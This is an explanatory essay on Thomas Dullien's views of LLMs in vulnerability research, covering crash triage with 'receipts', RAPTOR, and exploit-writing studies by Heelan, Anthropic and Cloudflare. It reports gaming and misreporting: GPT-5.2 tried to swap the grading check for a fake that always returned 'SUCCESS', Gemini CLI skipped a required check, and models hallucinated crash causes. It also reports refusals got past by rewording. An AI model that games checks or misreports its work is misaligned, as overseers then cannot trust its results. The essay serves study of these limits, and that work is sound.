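# Thomas Dullien (Halvar Flake) on what language models can and cannot do in finding software vulnerabilities

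## Who Thomas Dullien is and why he doubted machine learning in security, up to 2024

Thomas Dullien, known in computer security by his hacker name Halvar Flake, is a German mathematician and computer scientist who has spent much of his career taking other people's programs apart. For years he distrusted machine learning as a tool for attacking or defending computers, but since 2025 he has used large language models (LLMs) for security work. LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge quantities of text and can read and write program code. His opinion of them matters because he did security work by hand for years before any model attempted it.

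Dullien is a reverse engineer. He works out what a program does from its compiled machine code, without the source code its programmers wrote. He started as a teenager, according to the speaker biography for his keynote *Revisiting 2017* (2024). He later founded zynamics, which Google bought in 2011. Its best-known tool, BinDiff, compares two compiled versions of a program and picks out what changed. Comparing the versions before and after a security update can show roughly where the flaw was, which helps defenders check the update but also helps attackers exploit the flaw in systems that haven't installed it yet.

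At Google, Dullien worked in Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. At least one vendor's page has since described him as the team's former head, but the programme for his 2018 talk *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* at IMDEA Software, a research institute in Spain, listed him as "Security Researcher, Google Project Zero". He then moved to computational efficiency, which means doing the same computing with less hardware, at the start-up optimyze and at Elastic, the company that bought it. His website lists a January 2024 post titled "The end of my Elastic/optimyze journey".

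### From a bug to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something its owner does not allow. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and turning a bug into a working attack takes several kinds of work that require different skills.

One way to find a bug is to read the code. Another is fuzzing, which means running the program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A long fuzzing run can produce hundreds of crashes that come from a handful of mistakes, so the next job is crash triage, working out why the program crashed and whether the cause matters for security. Triage is hard because a program can crash a long way from the mistake that caused it. For example, one routine writes past the end of its own memory, and an unrelated routine fails much later when it uses the damaged data. Some crashes only let an attacker stop the program, while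 others give him a way to take it over.

The last job is to write the exploit, an input or program that makes practical use of the vulnerability. It has to work on a machine the attacker cannot see into, and against defences designed to stop exploits.

Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the next. A fuzzer can produce a thousand crashes without explaining any of them, and a correct explanation of a bug is still not an exploit. Someone who reads a published description of a vulnerability may be able to write an exploit for it even if they had no chance of finding the bug themselves. So when somebody reports that an AI system "hacked" something, it helps to ask which of the jobs it did and what it had to start from. Anthropic, the AI developer, describes exploit writing as historically the step most limited by a shortage of reverse-engineering expertise, in a report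 on models that have since begun to write exploits on their own.

### What an exploit is

For decades practitioners worked without a formal definition of an exploit. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) collected some of their informal ones, including "I recognize an exploit when I see it" and "Magic". He thought the vagueness did damage. He wrote that most defenders had no first-hand experience of a modern exploit, so they argued about whether a countermeasure would "raise the bar" without being able to say by how much, or whether the attacker would have to do the extra work once or every time.

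Dullien gave his own definition in a 2017 paper, *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. It formalized an idea that was already common among exploit writers, that writing an exploit is a form of programming. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces that idea through a series of talks, including one Dullien gave in 2011.

It starts from the idea that any program is an attempt to imitate, on a general-purpose computer, an ideal machine that does only the job the programmer wanted. Most of the time, the computer's memory corresponds to a valid state of that machine or to a harmless intermediate step between two such states. A bug or hardware fault can push the computer into a state that corresponds to nothing in the design, which Dullien calls a weird state. The program cannot detect this, so it keeps applying its ordinary operations to data that no longer fit the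 assumptions built into its code, and each new input moves it from one weird state to another.

Whoever sends the inputs is now programming a computer that nobody intended to build, the "weird machine" of the title, and an exploit is a program for that machine. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a good starting condition, entering the weird state from there, and then programming the weird machine until it breaks one of the design's security guarantees.

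He works this through on a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret and releases a secret only to someone who sends the right password. The attacker gets one unusual power: once, at a moment he chooses, he may flip a single bit of the server's memory. One version of the server keeps its records in a linked list, where each record consists of a password, a secret and a pointer to the next record. The attack on it goes like this:

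1. The attacker stores three pairs of his own, and the victim stores one. The attacker then retrieves two of his pairs and stores two new ones, which arranges the list in an order that suits him. Nothing has gone wrong so far.
2. He flips one bit, so that a pointer now leads one memory cell too far. The server reads the next record out of step and takes the attacker's own stored secret for a password.
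3. He sends that value, which of course he knows. The server accepts it, releases the misread "record" and, in tidying up, overwrites the victim's password with a number from its own bookkeeping.
4. He sends that number as the password and receives the victim's secret.

The other version keeps the same data in a plain array with no pointers. Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives the attacker no significant advantage here, because an attacker without it could achieve the same things in at most 10,000 additional steps. The two programs do the same job and face the same corruption, but only one is exploitable. The attacker doesn't take control of which instructions the processor runs in either case, although many people thought that was what exploitation meant.

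Experts often misjudge whether a flaw can be exploited, and Dullien lists cases in which much of the field thought a flaw harmless until somebody exploited it. One is Rowhammer, a hardware defect that makes bits in memory chips flip, which he and Mark Seaborn used in 2015 to gain control of a computer's operating system. He suspects the errors come from the nature of the task. A vulnerability gives the attacker a programming language that nobody designed or has used before, and the attacker has to discover by experiment what its instructions do. If a person or a tool fails to find an exploit, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. Practice with one target remains useful, since similar versions of a program tend to produce similar weird machines. In the 2016 slides he describes attackers who specialise in a single program and build up libraries of reusable parts.

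### His doubts about machine learning

On 4 July 2024, Dullien opened *Some experiments to help me understand Neural Nets better, post 1 of N* by writing that he had "been a sceptic of using ML and AI in adversarial (security) scenarios forever". He gave no reasons. In the rest of the post, he trains small neural networks to reproduce a picture of a circle and watches how they do it, because he likes to play with many simple examples before he forms a theory.

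In 2017 Dullien gave a keynote on the role of AI in attack and defence at ZeroNights, a security conference in Moscow. He returned to the subject on 24 February 2024 with *Revisiting 2017*, a talk at Ringzer0's BOOTSTRAP24 conference in Austin. In the abstract he promised to discuss what had and had not changed in seven years, but did not give his answers.

Dullien gave his fullest written reasons for these doubts in *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)*, a post of 10 July 2024. In it he argues against the idea that a superintelligent AI could suddenly wipe out humanity through a series of steps nobody could stop. The post is not about security tools and is not a considered verdict on them, but several of its arguments about conflict and about what can be learned from text also apply to hacking.

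AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, worked because the rules of Go are known and never change, and because a computer can judge positions and play out many possible futures with little computation. Dullien replied that reality meets none of these conditions. The rules of adversarial games "are not stable in time", since the opponent can change them. He made a related point from military wargaming, where moves fail at random and nearly every move gives the other side an opening. He was baffled that the AI in the doom scenarios could string together moves with almost no risk and leave no trace. Anyone who breaks into a defended network faces the same problem, because somebody may notice any step.

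Dullien also argues that some knowledge is never written down. Nobody becomes a good chef by reading cookbooks, he writes. He thinks it safe to assume that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document the major chipmakers ever put on a computer, yet China still could not make cutting-edge chips because the documents lacked the detail of how to actually do it. Exploit writing looks like a similar skill. In the weird-machines paper, Dullien had complained that exploit writers dislike formal publication and pass on much of what they know as folklore. He did not connect the two points himself, but together they would give a reason to expect little from a model that had only read about exploits.

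He also doubted that LLMs could get far from their training text. Models can pick up new information from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but he judged this ability "extremely limited". His evidence was that every model at the time failed when asked for a sequence of words in which each neighbouring pair is rare or absent in the training data. If that limit were general, LLMs would work poorly in a programming language that nobody has used before. The test is narrow support for such a broad conclusion, though, because a model can fail at strange word pairs and still reason well about unfamiliar code.

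Dullien's arguments apply less to exploit development than they first seem to. An exploit developer usually has a copy of the target, where the rules are fixed, a test run takes seconds, and nobody is watching. That is closer to Go than to war, although a half-finished game of Go can be scored, while a half-finished exploit mostly just crashes the program. Dullien nearly made this point at the end of his post, where he called software a realm in which theory is close to practice most of the time, thanks to generations of chip engineers. His arguments give more reason to doubt that an AI could run a long campaign against alert defenders than that it could write an exploit against a local copy, but he did not make that distinction in 2024.

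### A claim of success, and a rebuttal

By then other researchers were reporting that LLMs could hack. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested models on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched. (A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not know about.) Most of the 15 were in web applications. The researchers used 91 lines of code to connect each model to a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. They also gave it the flaw's public description from the CVE database, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

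GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, the widely reported 87%. A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those, so memorisation does not explain the result.

Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, down from 13. Fang and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. Their own follow-up casts some doubt on that conclusion, because GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability without the description in a third of the cases, about five of the 15, but exploited only one of those. Part of the explanation may be that, as they observed, the agent tended to settle on one type of attack and not go back to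 try another. Or the description may have included more useful information than just what the flaw was.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf thought it was. He had already criticised an earlier paper by the same group in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), and in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) he went through the new list of flaws. For 11 of them he found very simple published exploits, linked from the official US vulnerability database, which an agent with web search could have fetched. He also gave GPT-4, without web access, the bare description of one flaw in the container software runc. It failed because the description leaves out a detail that the published exploits contain. He concluded that the agent worked as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" and had shown no new ability to write exploits.

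This is a strong objection, though Rohlf could not prove that the agent copied anything. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt on ethical grounds, and Rohlf pointed out that nobody could check without the code and the model's outputs. The paper's cost comparison gives his objection some support, because it assumes that a human expert would need 30 minutes per vulnerability, which is less than a hard exploit takes. At that rate the expert would cost $25 per vulnerability, compared with $8.80 for each success by GPT-4.

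Practitioners received Rohlf's piece well. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended it on Dailydave, a long-running security mailing list, the day after it appeared. Researchers nonetheless kept working on the harder task of getting agents to exploit flaws nobody had described to them. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, whose abstract Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, concedes that earlier agents did poorly at this and proposes having several agents work together.

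Dullien does not appear to have commented publicly on Fang and colleagues' paper or on the reply to it, though Rohlf's objections are consistent with the scepticism Dullien expressed that July.

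## His own tests of coding agents in 2025

A year later, Dullien was regularly using two coding agents, which are LLMs that can read files, run commands and act on the results. He still refused to describe LLMs in human terms. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*, posted on 6 July 2025, he calls an LLM a function that generates sequences of words. The function represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, so a text is a path through that space. It uses the path so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

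The post is mainly about AI safety, but its argument about unwanted output is also relevant to how far to trust an LLM's work. It is easy to calculate the probability that a model will produce a particular sequence of words, but nobody can add up the probabilities of all the undesirable sequences, because people can describe "undesirable" only by giving examples. So nobody can guarantee that a model will go wrong at most once in a given number of runs. If you connect such a model to a computer's command line, Dullien writes, "literally anything can happen". He does not mention bug reports, but the same reasoning seems to apply to them. Nobody can list every false explanation of a crash in advance, so somebody has to check each explanation once the model has written it.

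Despite this, he wrote that LLMs already solved many problems that no earlier algorithm could, and he expected the number to keep growing for a while. He thought they might change the world as much as electrification did, even without further progress.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replied three days later in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*. He agreed that LLMs predict sequences of language and that human brains are far more complex, but he still thought human terms were useful. A model fresh from its first training only continues text, and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it further until it behaves like one consistent, helpful person, so calling one model more obsequious than another is a short and accurate way to describe a real difference between them. Goedecke also made a moral argument, that people have often been wrong to deny others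 an inner life.

Goedecke went further in 2026, arguing in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating agents as human-like is the better way to predict what they will do. His example was a group of OpenAI's agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. During the hack, some agents worked for the benefit of the group, and others argued or refused to cooperate.

Dullien's and Goedecke's views lead to much the same advice for someone reading a crash report. In Dullien's view, a fluent report is a likely sequence of words, which is no evidence that it is true. In Goedecke's view, an assistant trained to be helpful will probably supply a root cause when a user asks for one, whether or not it has found one.

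### One prompt, two agents

On 11 July 2025 Dullien published a small comparison of his two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, in *Understand Neural Nets better, post 5 of N*. The comparison was unrelated to security and used a program from the neural-network experiments he had begun in 2024. The program regularly drew a map of how the network divided up the picture it was learning. For each of about a million pixels, it ran the network, recorded which units were active and condensed that pattern into a short code called a hash. It computed the hashes on the main processor instead of the much faster graphics chip. Ten training steps took about half a second, but drawing one map took over a minute.

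He gave both agents the same prompt, asking them to plan how to compute the hash on the graphics chip, write the code and rerun the program. They also had to confirm that generating the map took less time, that ten training steps and a map together took less time, and that the image had not changed. He included the second check because it is "frightfully easy" to speed up the map but slow down the training by more than the time saved.

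Claude Code got it right on the first try. Gemini CLI also wrote new code, but didn't check that the image stayed the same. When Dullien ran the code, the image was different, the regions of the map had disappeared and even the training results had changed. He told Gemini CLI about these problems and asked it to check properly. Its next version worked and ran slightly faster than Claude's.

Dullien found one of the causes by reading the code. His program started from a fixed seed, so every run drew the same sequence of random numbers. Gemini's version drew extra numbers for its hash, which changed every later number in the sequence. The network then trained differently, so results from before and after the change were not comparable. A mistake like this is easy to miss because the program still runs.

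Dullien ran each agent once, on one prompt. That is too little to show which agent is better, and he did not claim to have shown this. He gave no figure for the speed-up, calling it only "pretty significant", but this was the first time a coding assistant had helped him optimise code in a nontrivial way. Gemini CLI had a clear instruction to compare the images and everything it needed to do so, but it left the comparison out, and Dullien had to do it himself.

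### Teaching Claude Code to triage crashes

In *Ask your LLM for receipts*, a post of 12 December 2025, Dullien described a security project, which he called a toy. He wanted to know how well he could equip Claude Code to triage crashes in C++ code on its own, and he used a few crashes of ffmpeg, a widely used open-source program for converting video and audio.

At first the results were bad. Claude Code hallucinated root causes that had no basis in what the program had done.

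Dullien had noticed that LLMs do better when their results can be checked immediately. Fixing his slow map was such a task, since anyone could time the program and compare two images. Crash triage is harder to check because it produces an explanation of how a mistake led to a crash, and no test can confirm that the explanation is true. Exploits are easier to check because an attack either works or fails, and the security researcher Sean Heelan relied on this in his later experiments.

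Dullien's remedy had two parts. He gave the model a detailed record of what the program had done, and he made it cite that record at every step. The record came from four sources:

- A function trace lists every function the program entered and left, in order. To produce it, the compiler adds a small logging call at the start and end of each function.
- Coverage data show which lines of source code ran. If an explanation depends on a line that never ran, it is false.
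- A special build of the program checks memory accesses as they happen and stops at the first invalid one it detects. The tool for this is called AddressSanitizer.
- A replayable recording, made with the debugger rr, reproduces one run of the program exactly. Every pointer has the same value at each replay, and the user can also step backwards from the crash to find out where a pointer went wrong.

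With these, the model could look up most of what it had previously guessed.

The first agent writes the explanation. It traces the faulty pointer from where the program reserved the memory to where it crashed, and it must support each step with what Dullien calls receipts, which are concrete evidence such as a location in the code or a recorded pointer value. *Crash Analysis*, a documentation page for the agents, requires each step to include a file name and line number, the code at that line, the debugger commands that show the value, and the actual output of those commands. The page dates from 2026, so some of these details may have been added after Dullien's experiment.

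A second agent checks the explanation and rejects it if any step lacks evidence. According to the same page, the agent starts with tests that require no understanding. The explanation must contain at least three pieces of debugger output and five different memory addresses. It must not contain "likely", "probably" or "should show", since these words tend to appear where the model is guessing. If the explanation fails any of these tests, the agent rejects it without reading further.

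The second agent checks the content only after that. It checks that every function in the explanation appears in the function trace, that every line appears in the coverage data, and that the pointer value at the end of each step is the value at the start of the next. If something is missing, it writes a rebuttal with an example of the evidence required, and the first agent tries again.

In Dullien's design, this loop runs until the second agent accepts the explanation. RAPTOR, the tool to which Dullien contributed his agents, limits the loop to three rounds, according to its *Agents and Skills* documentation. After the explanation is accepted, the system pauses so that a person can review the report before any agent writes a fix. The reviewer can check the explanation by running the listed commands on the recording and seeing whether the same values come up.

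Dullien objects to asking a second model whether the first one's explanation is convincing, because LLMs are good at convincing prose and a well-written explanation may persuade the second model even if it is false. His second agent instead checks whether each step has its receipt and whether the receipts fit together. Good writing doesn't help an explanation pass these checks, or the tests that count addresses and search for banned words.

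These checks can be fooled, though, because counting memory addresses doesn't distinguish recorded addresses from invented ones. The second agent or a person has to replay the recording to catch the invented ones. Gemini CLI's omission in July is a reason not to assume that an agent will run a check just because its instructions call for one.

### A pointer with three receipts

Here is an invented example, with short decimal addresses in place of the long hexadecimal ones that real programs use. A video program crashes while it reads a damaged file, and AddressSanitizer reports an invalid write at address 5120. The first agent offers this explanation:

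| Step | Location | What the code does | Value in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `decoder.c`, line 40 | Reserves 100 bytes for a row of pixels | The memory starts at 5000 |
| 2 | `decoder.c`, line 72 | Moves the pointer forward by a distance read from the file | The distance is 120, and the pointer goes from 5000 to 5120 |
| 3 | `copy.c`, line 15 | Writes a byte to wherever the pointer leads | The pointer is 5120 |

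The reserved memory runs from 5000 to 5099, so the write lands outside it. The values are also consistent, since step 1 ends at 5000, where step 2 begins, and step 2 ends at 5120, the address in AddressSanitizer's report.

Suppose the agent had guessed that some other line moved the pointer by 20. The pointer would then be at 5020, which is inside the reserved memory and doesn't match the crash. The second agent could reject the explanation without knowing anything about video. If the other line had never run, the coverage data would also rule out the explanation.

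Correct receipts can still support a wrong explanation. The first agent might conclude that line 72 should have refused any distance of 100 or more, when the video format actually allows rows of 200 bytes and the real mistake is on line 40, which reserved too little memory. All three receipts would be the same in both cases, but in the second case a new check on line 72 would make the program reject valid videos. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to know what the programmer intended. RAPTOR's format requires the first agent to state that intention and the assumption that the program violated, but a recording of memory addresses cannot confirm either.

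### Why errors in single steps matter

A calculation, which is not Dullien's, shows why it makes sense to check every step. If a model gets each of the five steps in an explanation right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 98% per step, it is about 90%. A second agent would raise the per-step rate from 90% to 98% if it caught four out of five wrong steps and the first agent corrected them.

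The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Neither is likely to hold for real crash explanations. A model that misidentifies the memory in step 1 will probably follow the wrong pointer in later steps, so its errors will cluster. The second agent may also overlook the same things as the first, since both are LLMs and may even be the same model. And 90% is only the chance that every step is right; the conclusion can still be wrong, as with the video program.

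### How strong the evidence is

Dullien's experiment is evidence that the method can work, but it does not show how often. He tested only a few crashes, all from one program, and published no success rate. He also had no baseline, such as the same model with the same recordings but no second agent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the recordings and how much from the demand for evidence.

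One outside test suggests that the data matter a great deal. In Undo's *We Let AI Debug a GDB Crash*, an engineer at the company asked several models to explain a crash in GDB, a widely used debugger. The models found the cause when they had a replayable recording but failed every time without one, even though they could add logging, rebuild the program and run it again. Undo concluded that LLMs "don't struggle with reasoning; they struggle with guessing". But Undo sells the technology that makes such recordings, and the test covered a single bug.

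The method also has practical limits. According to the command's manual page, also called *Crash Analysis*, rr works only on Linux and a recording can take up hundreds of megabytes. The agents also need the source code, since they rebuild the program several times. An attacker who has only the compiled program, as Dullien did in much of his own work, could not use the method as it stands.

Receipts also cover only the first half of triage, the cause of the crash, and not whether the crash matters for security. The manual's sample report gives evidence that the program crashed because it copied data of a length the attacker chose into a fixed-size buffer. It also lists "remote code execution" among the consequences, meaning that an attacker could run his own code on the victim's machine, but none of its evidence shows whether he could. Dullien's earlier work on exploitability is a good reason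 to distrust such a claim.

### RAPTOR

Dullien contributed to RAPTOR, a set of instructions and programs that turns Claude Code into a security agent. *RAPTOR*, the project's own description by Evron, Cuthbert and colleagues, lists him as one of five authors. The name stands for "Recursive Autonomous Penetration Testing and Observation Robot", which the developers say they chose because they wanted to call the tool RAPTOR. It is free to use and modify under the MIT licence. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the project began on 17 October 2025, and by the end of January 2026 more than 1,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it.

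Dullien contributed the crash-analysis command. An early project description presented it as a way to analyse an ffmpeg crash, but the later documentation covers any C or C++ program. The user supplies only the URLs of a bug report and the source code. Agents then fetch the report, work out how to build the program, reproduce the crash and collect the data before the analysis begins. Most of this is written as plain-text instructions, so a reader can see what each agent has to do.

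The rest of RAPTOR runs established tools that scan source code for suspicious patterns, fuzzes compiled programs, and uses an LLM to judge the results and write exploits and patches. A separate procedure for assessing exploitability starts from the rule that a flaw is exploitable until someone proves otherwise. That fits Dullien's older view that a failed attempt at an exploit proves little, though the documentation does not credit the rule to him. Users can also ask the agent to adopt one of nine expert personas, including one named after Dullien and the security researcher Charlie Miller.

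Evron and colleagues call RAPTOR "a quick hack" that they built in their free time, "held together by vibe coding and duct tape". Vibe coding means letting an LLM write the code without much supervision. They warn that RAPTOR installs other tools without asking unless the user runs it in a prepared container, and that its module for testing websites is only a stub.

*RAPTOR*'s performance figures are weak evidence too. According to its documentation overview, its LLM check removes 60–80% of the false alarms from code scans, but the overview describes no test behind the number. *RAPTOR*'s developers also published a benchmark for exploit writing, which they label "very much" experimental. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 all passed, at about three cents per vulnerability, while models running on the user's own computer often produced broken code. To pass, a model had to write C code that compiles,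 but code can compile without exploiting anything.

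## Models that write exploits on their own, and his response, up to late 2026

Dullien added two posts to his website in the first half of 2026, neither of them about models that write exploits. *Slightly safer vibecoding by adopting old hacker habits*, posted on 24 March, responds to public worries about programming with agents, including two kinds of attack that endanger the person who runs the agent. In a supply-chain attack, somebody plants malicious code in a package that other programmers install. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

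There is no known comment by Dullien on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that drew most of the attention that spring, or on other models that write exploits, though he may have made one on social media. There is also no known statement from him on whether such models help attackers or defenders more. On 15 June, however, he wrote about how models get better at hard tasks and how competitors catch up.

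Dullien argues that developers have run out of human-written text to train on, so most of the past year's progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning. They give a model a problem it solves only occasionally, run many copies and keep the few solutions that work. Then they adjust the model so it succeeds more often. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, developers need hundreds or thousands of attempts to collect a useful variety of solutions. A hundred attempts have a 37% chance of producing no solution. Once a company sells access to the improved model, competitors can skip this expensive search by asking the model for solutions and training their own models on them. Some AI companies call this a "distillation attack", a term Dullien rejects as moralising about a business problem.

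He was not writing about security. If his argument also holds for exploits, a company that gives its best exploit-writing model only to chosen partners slows the spread of the skill while access is restricted, but probably not for long afterward.

The method depends on being able to tell which solutions work, and this is easier for exploits than for bug reports or explanations of crashes. Dullien did not draw this contrast, but it helps explain what other researchers found in 2025 and 2026.

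### A hundred tries at one bug

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Sean Heelan measured how often OpenAI's model o3 could find a bug he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The bug was a use-after-free, meaning the code keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it. o3 had no tools and couldn't run anything. Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code and a short description of ksmbd, and told it to look for use-after-frees but to prefer reporting nothing to reporting a false bug.

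Heelan ran this 100 times. o3 found the bug in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was none. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false alarms, which brings the total to 102, so he may have counted a few runs twice. About two in nine of o3's 36 reports were right, and the experiment relied on Heelan to identify them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug three times, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

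He had also made the task easier by including every function up to three calls deep, because he knew the model had to look that far to understand this bug. Someone searching for an unknown bug could not have known that. When he gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead, it found the bug in one run out of 100.

However, the other reports from that larger test included a bug that Heelan had not known about. If one connection logs off, the kernel can free data that another connection is still using. This was a zero-day in code he had been auditing himself, and it has since been fixed. Some of o3's reports on the first bug also showed that his proposed fix for it was inadequate, though he doubted that he would have read them all closely enough to notice. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50, so although another hundred runs cost little, someone has to read many useless reports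 to find a useful one.

### Letting the agent test its own exploit

Heelan's next experiment did not rely on a person to read the models' output. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes how he built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and had them write exploits for a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He chose QuickJS, but another of his agents had found the vulnerability. The agents writing the exploits received a bug report, an input that triggered the vulnerability and ordinary debugging tools, but no advice on how to write an exploit.

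Heelan varied the defences and the goal, such as opening a command shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus solved four. According to *Anamnesis*, his technical write-up, Opus failed all ten of its runs on one of the remaining two. He never tried Opus on the other, which was the hardest, because it had struggled with similar tasks.

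The agents solved most scenarios in under an hour, and a full run with Opus cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or $150 including the agents running alongside it. It is less clear how often the agents failed, because in three scenarios Heelan stopped as soon as one agent using a given model succeeded. He also considered ten runs too few to rank the two models.

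He thought the most important part was the script that tested each exploit. In the shell scenarios, the script listened for a network connection and ran the exploit, giving it a command that would open one. QuickJS cannot make such a connection itself, so if one arrived, the exploit had worked. Without a test like this, Heelan writes, a hard task produces "all sorts of false positives and other nonsense".

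One scenario required exploits without any fixed memory addresses, so the script checked them differently, by asking Opus 4.5 whether it could see any such addresses. GPT-5.2 couldn't alter the script, so in one run it tried to replace the software that contacted Opus with a fake version that always returned "SUCCESS". Dullien worried that good prose might persuade a second model, but here GPT-5.2 tried to bypass the second model.

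Heelan had also installed rr, the recording debugger that Dullien's crash triage depends on, but he wasn't sure any agent had used it. An agent that can rerun its exploit and see the result may have less need for a record of what went wrong.

QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. The agents found no new general way to defeat any of the defences and instead used known gaps in them, as human exploit writers usually do. But GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, who could not find it written down anywhere, though he suspected that some professionals knew it. Dullien's 2024 post gave practitioners' unwritten knowledge as one reason for doubt. GPT-5.2's solution weakens that reason, because it shows that an agent with a reliable test can sometimes work out such knowledge by trial and error.

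Heelan published his code, prompts and raw data, so outsiders can check this experiment better than most others. Heise's *AI and Security* contrasts it with "Trust me, bro" reports about what Chinese attackers have supposedly done with AI.

Heelan concluded that the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) an organisation can afford would soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. He was less sure about work inside a victim's network, where an agent cannot try everything because one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the operation. Dullien had made much the same objection to AI doom scenarios in 2024. Heelan suggested watching whether companies manage to automate the work of the engineers who keep live systems running, since those engineers can't risk a wrong step either.

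### What Anthropic found with Mythos Preview

Heelan also asked AI companies to report how many tokens they had spent attacking real, hard targets and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. Anthropic partly did so on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a set of flaws that the earlier one, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and made partial progress another 29 times.

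A broader test better shows how often the model failed. Carlini and colleagues ran it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. It reached the lowest two of five grades 595 times. It took complete control of the program on ten targets, or about one run in 700, while Opus 4.6 never did.

To search for zero-days, Anthropic's staff chose the projects and gave the model little more than a request to find a vulnerability. The model could run the program and use a debugger, and each copy started from a different file. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find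 it.

In several hundred runs on ffmpeg, the program from Dullien's crash experiment, the model found a 16-year-old flaw and others, at a cost of about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues think the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

The model also helped people who could not have done the work themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to produce an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. This is the clearest case of uplift, the gain a person gets from using a model, but an anecdote doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

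The crashes are easy to trust because AddressSanitizer, the memory checker that Dullien also used, confirms them. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Severity, however, is a matter of judgement, so Anthropic hired experts, who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But a model had already filtered the findings, and Anthropic sent the experts only the most severe. Schneier objects in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that outsiders cannot tell whether the published examples are representative without knowing the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output.

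Anthropic also withheld most of its evidence because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. It published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints, of some of the documents. Outsiders will be able to use these later to confirm that Anthropic had the documents in April, but not that the exploits in them work.

### Cloudflare's experience with the same model

Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites and other applications, had early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's defensive programme and used it on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs but tended to stop before combining them into an attack, which Mythos Preview could do. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability had worried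 Anthropic most.

Mythos Preview wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, ran it and revised its idea if nothing happened. Cloudflare's staff spent much less time deciding whether a reported bug was real when the report came with a working demonstration. In general, though, models reported bugs whether or not the code had any, and reports hedged with words like "possibly" far outnumbered the solid ones.

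Cloudflare's false alarms were more common in C and C++, where Anthropic reported almost none. The results probably differ because Anthropic counted bugs after a crash had confirmed them, while Cloudflare counted everything its agents suspected and had set them to err on the side of reporting too much.

Cloudflare's engineers also put more work into directing the model than Anthropic did. They found that one general coding agent could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before it ran out of working memory. So they built a system, partly with the model's help, that typically runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one place. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding, much as the second agent does in Dullien's crash triage. Another checks whether an attacker's input can reach the bug from outside, which Cloudflare considers the most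 important stage.

Some of the model's patches fixed the original bug but broke something else. The model also refused some legitimate requests and then complied when the engineers reworded them, so Cloudflare warned against relying on its refusals as a safeguard. Cloudflare published no counts of real findings or false alarms, so outsiders cannot verify the improvement it reported.

### Reports and exploits in autumn 2026

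The open-source project curl shows how the burden of checking reports has shifted to the people who receive them. Its software transfers data over networks and has billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk on 6 October, Stenberg (2026) described how invented reports led him to end curl's payments for bug reports on 1 February. One report contained an invented function, debugger session, crash and register values. Because such a report appears to contain evidence, someone has to rerun the program to show that it is false.

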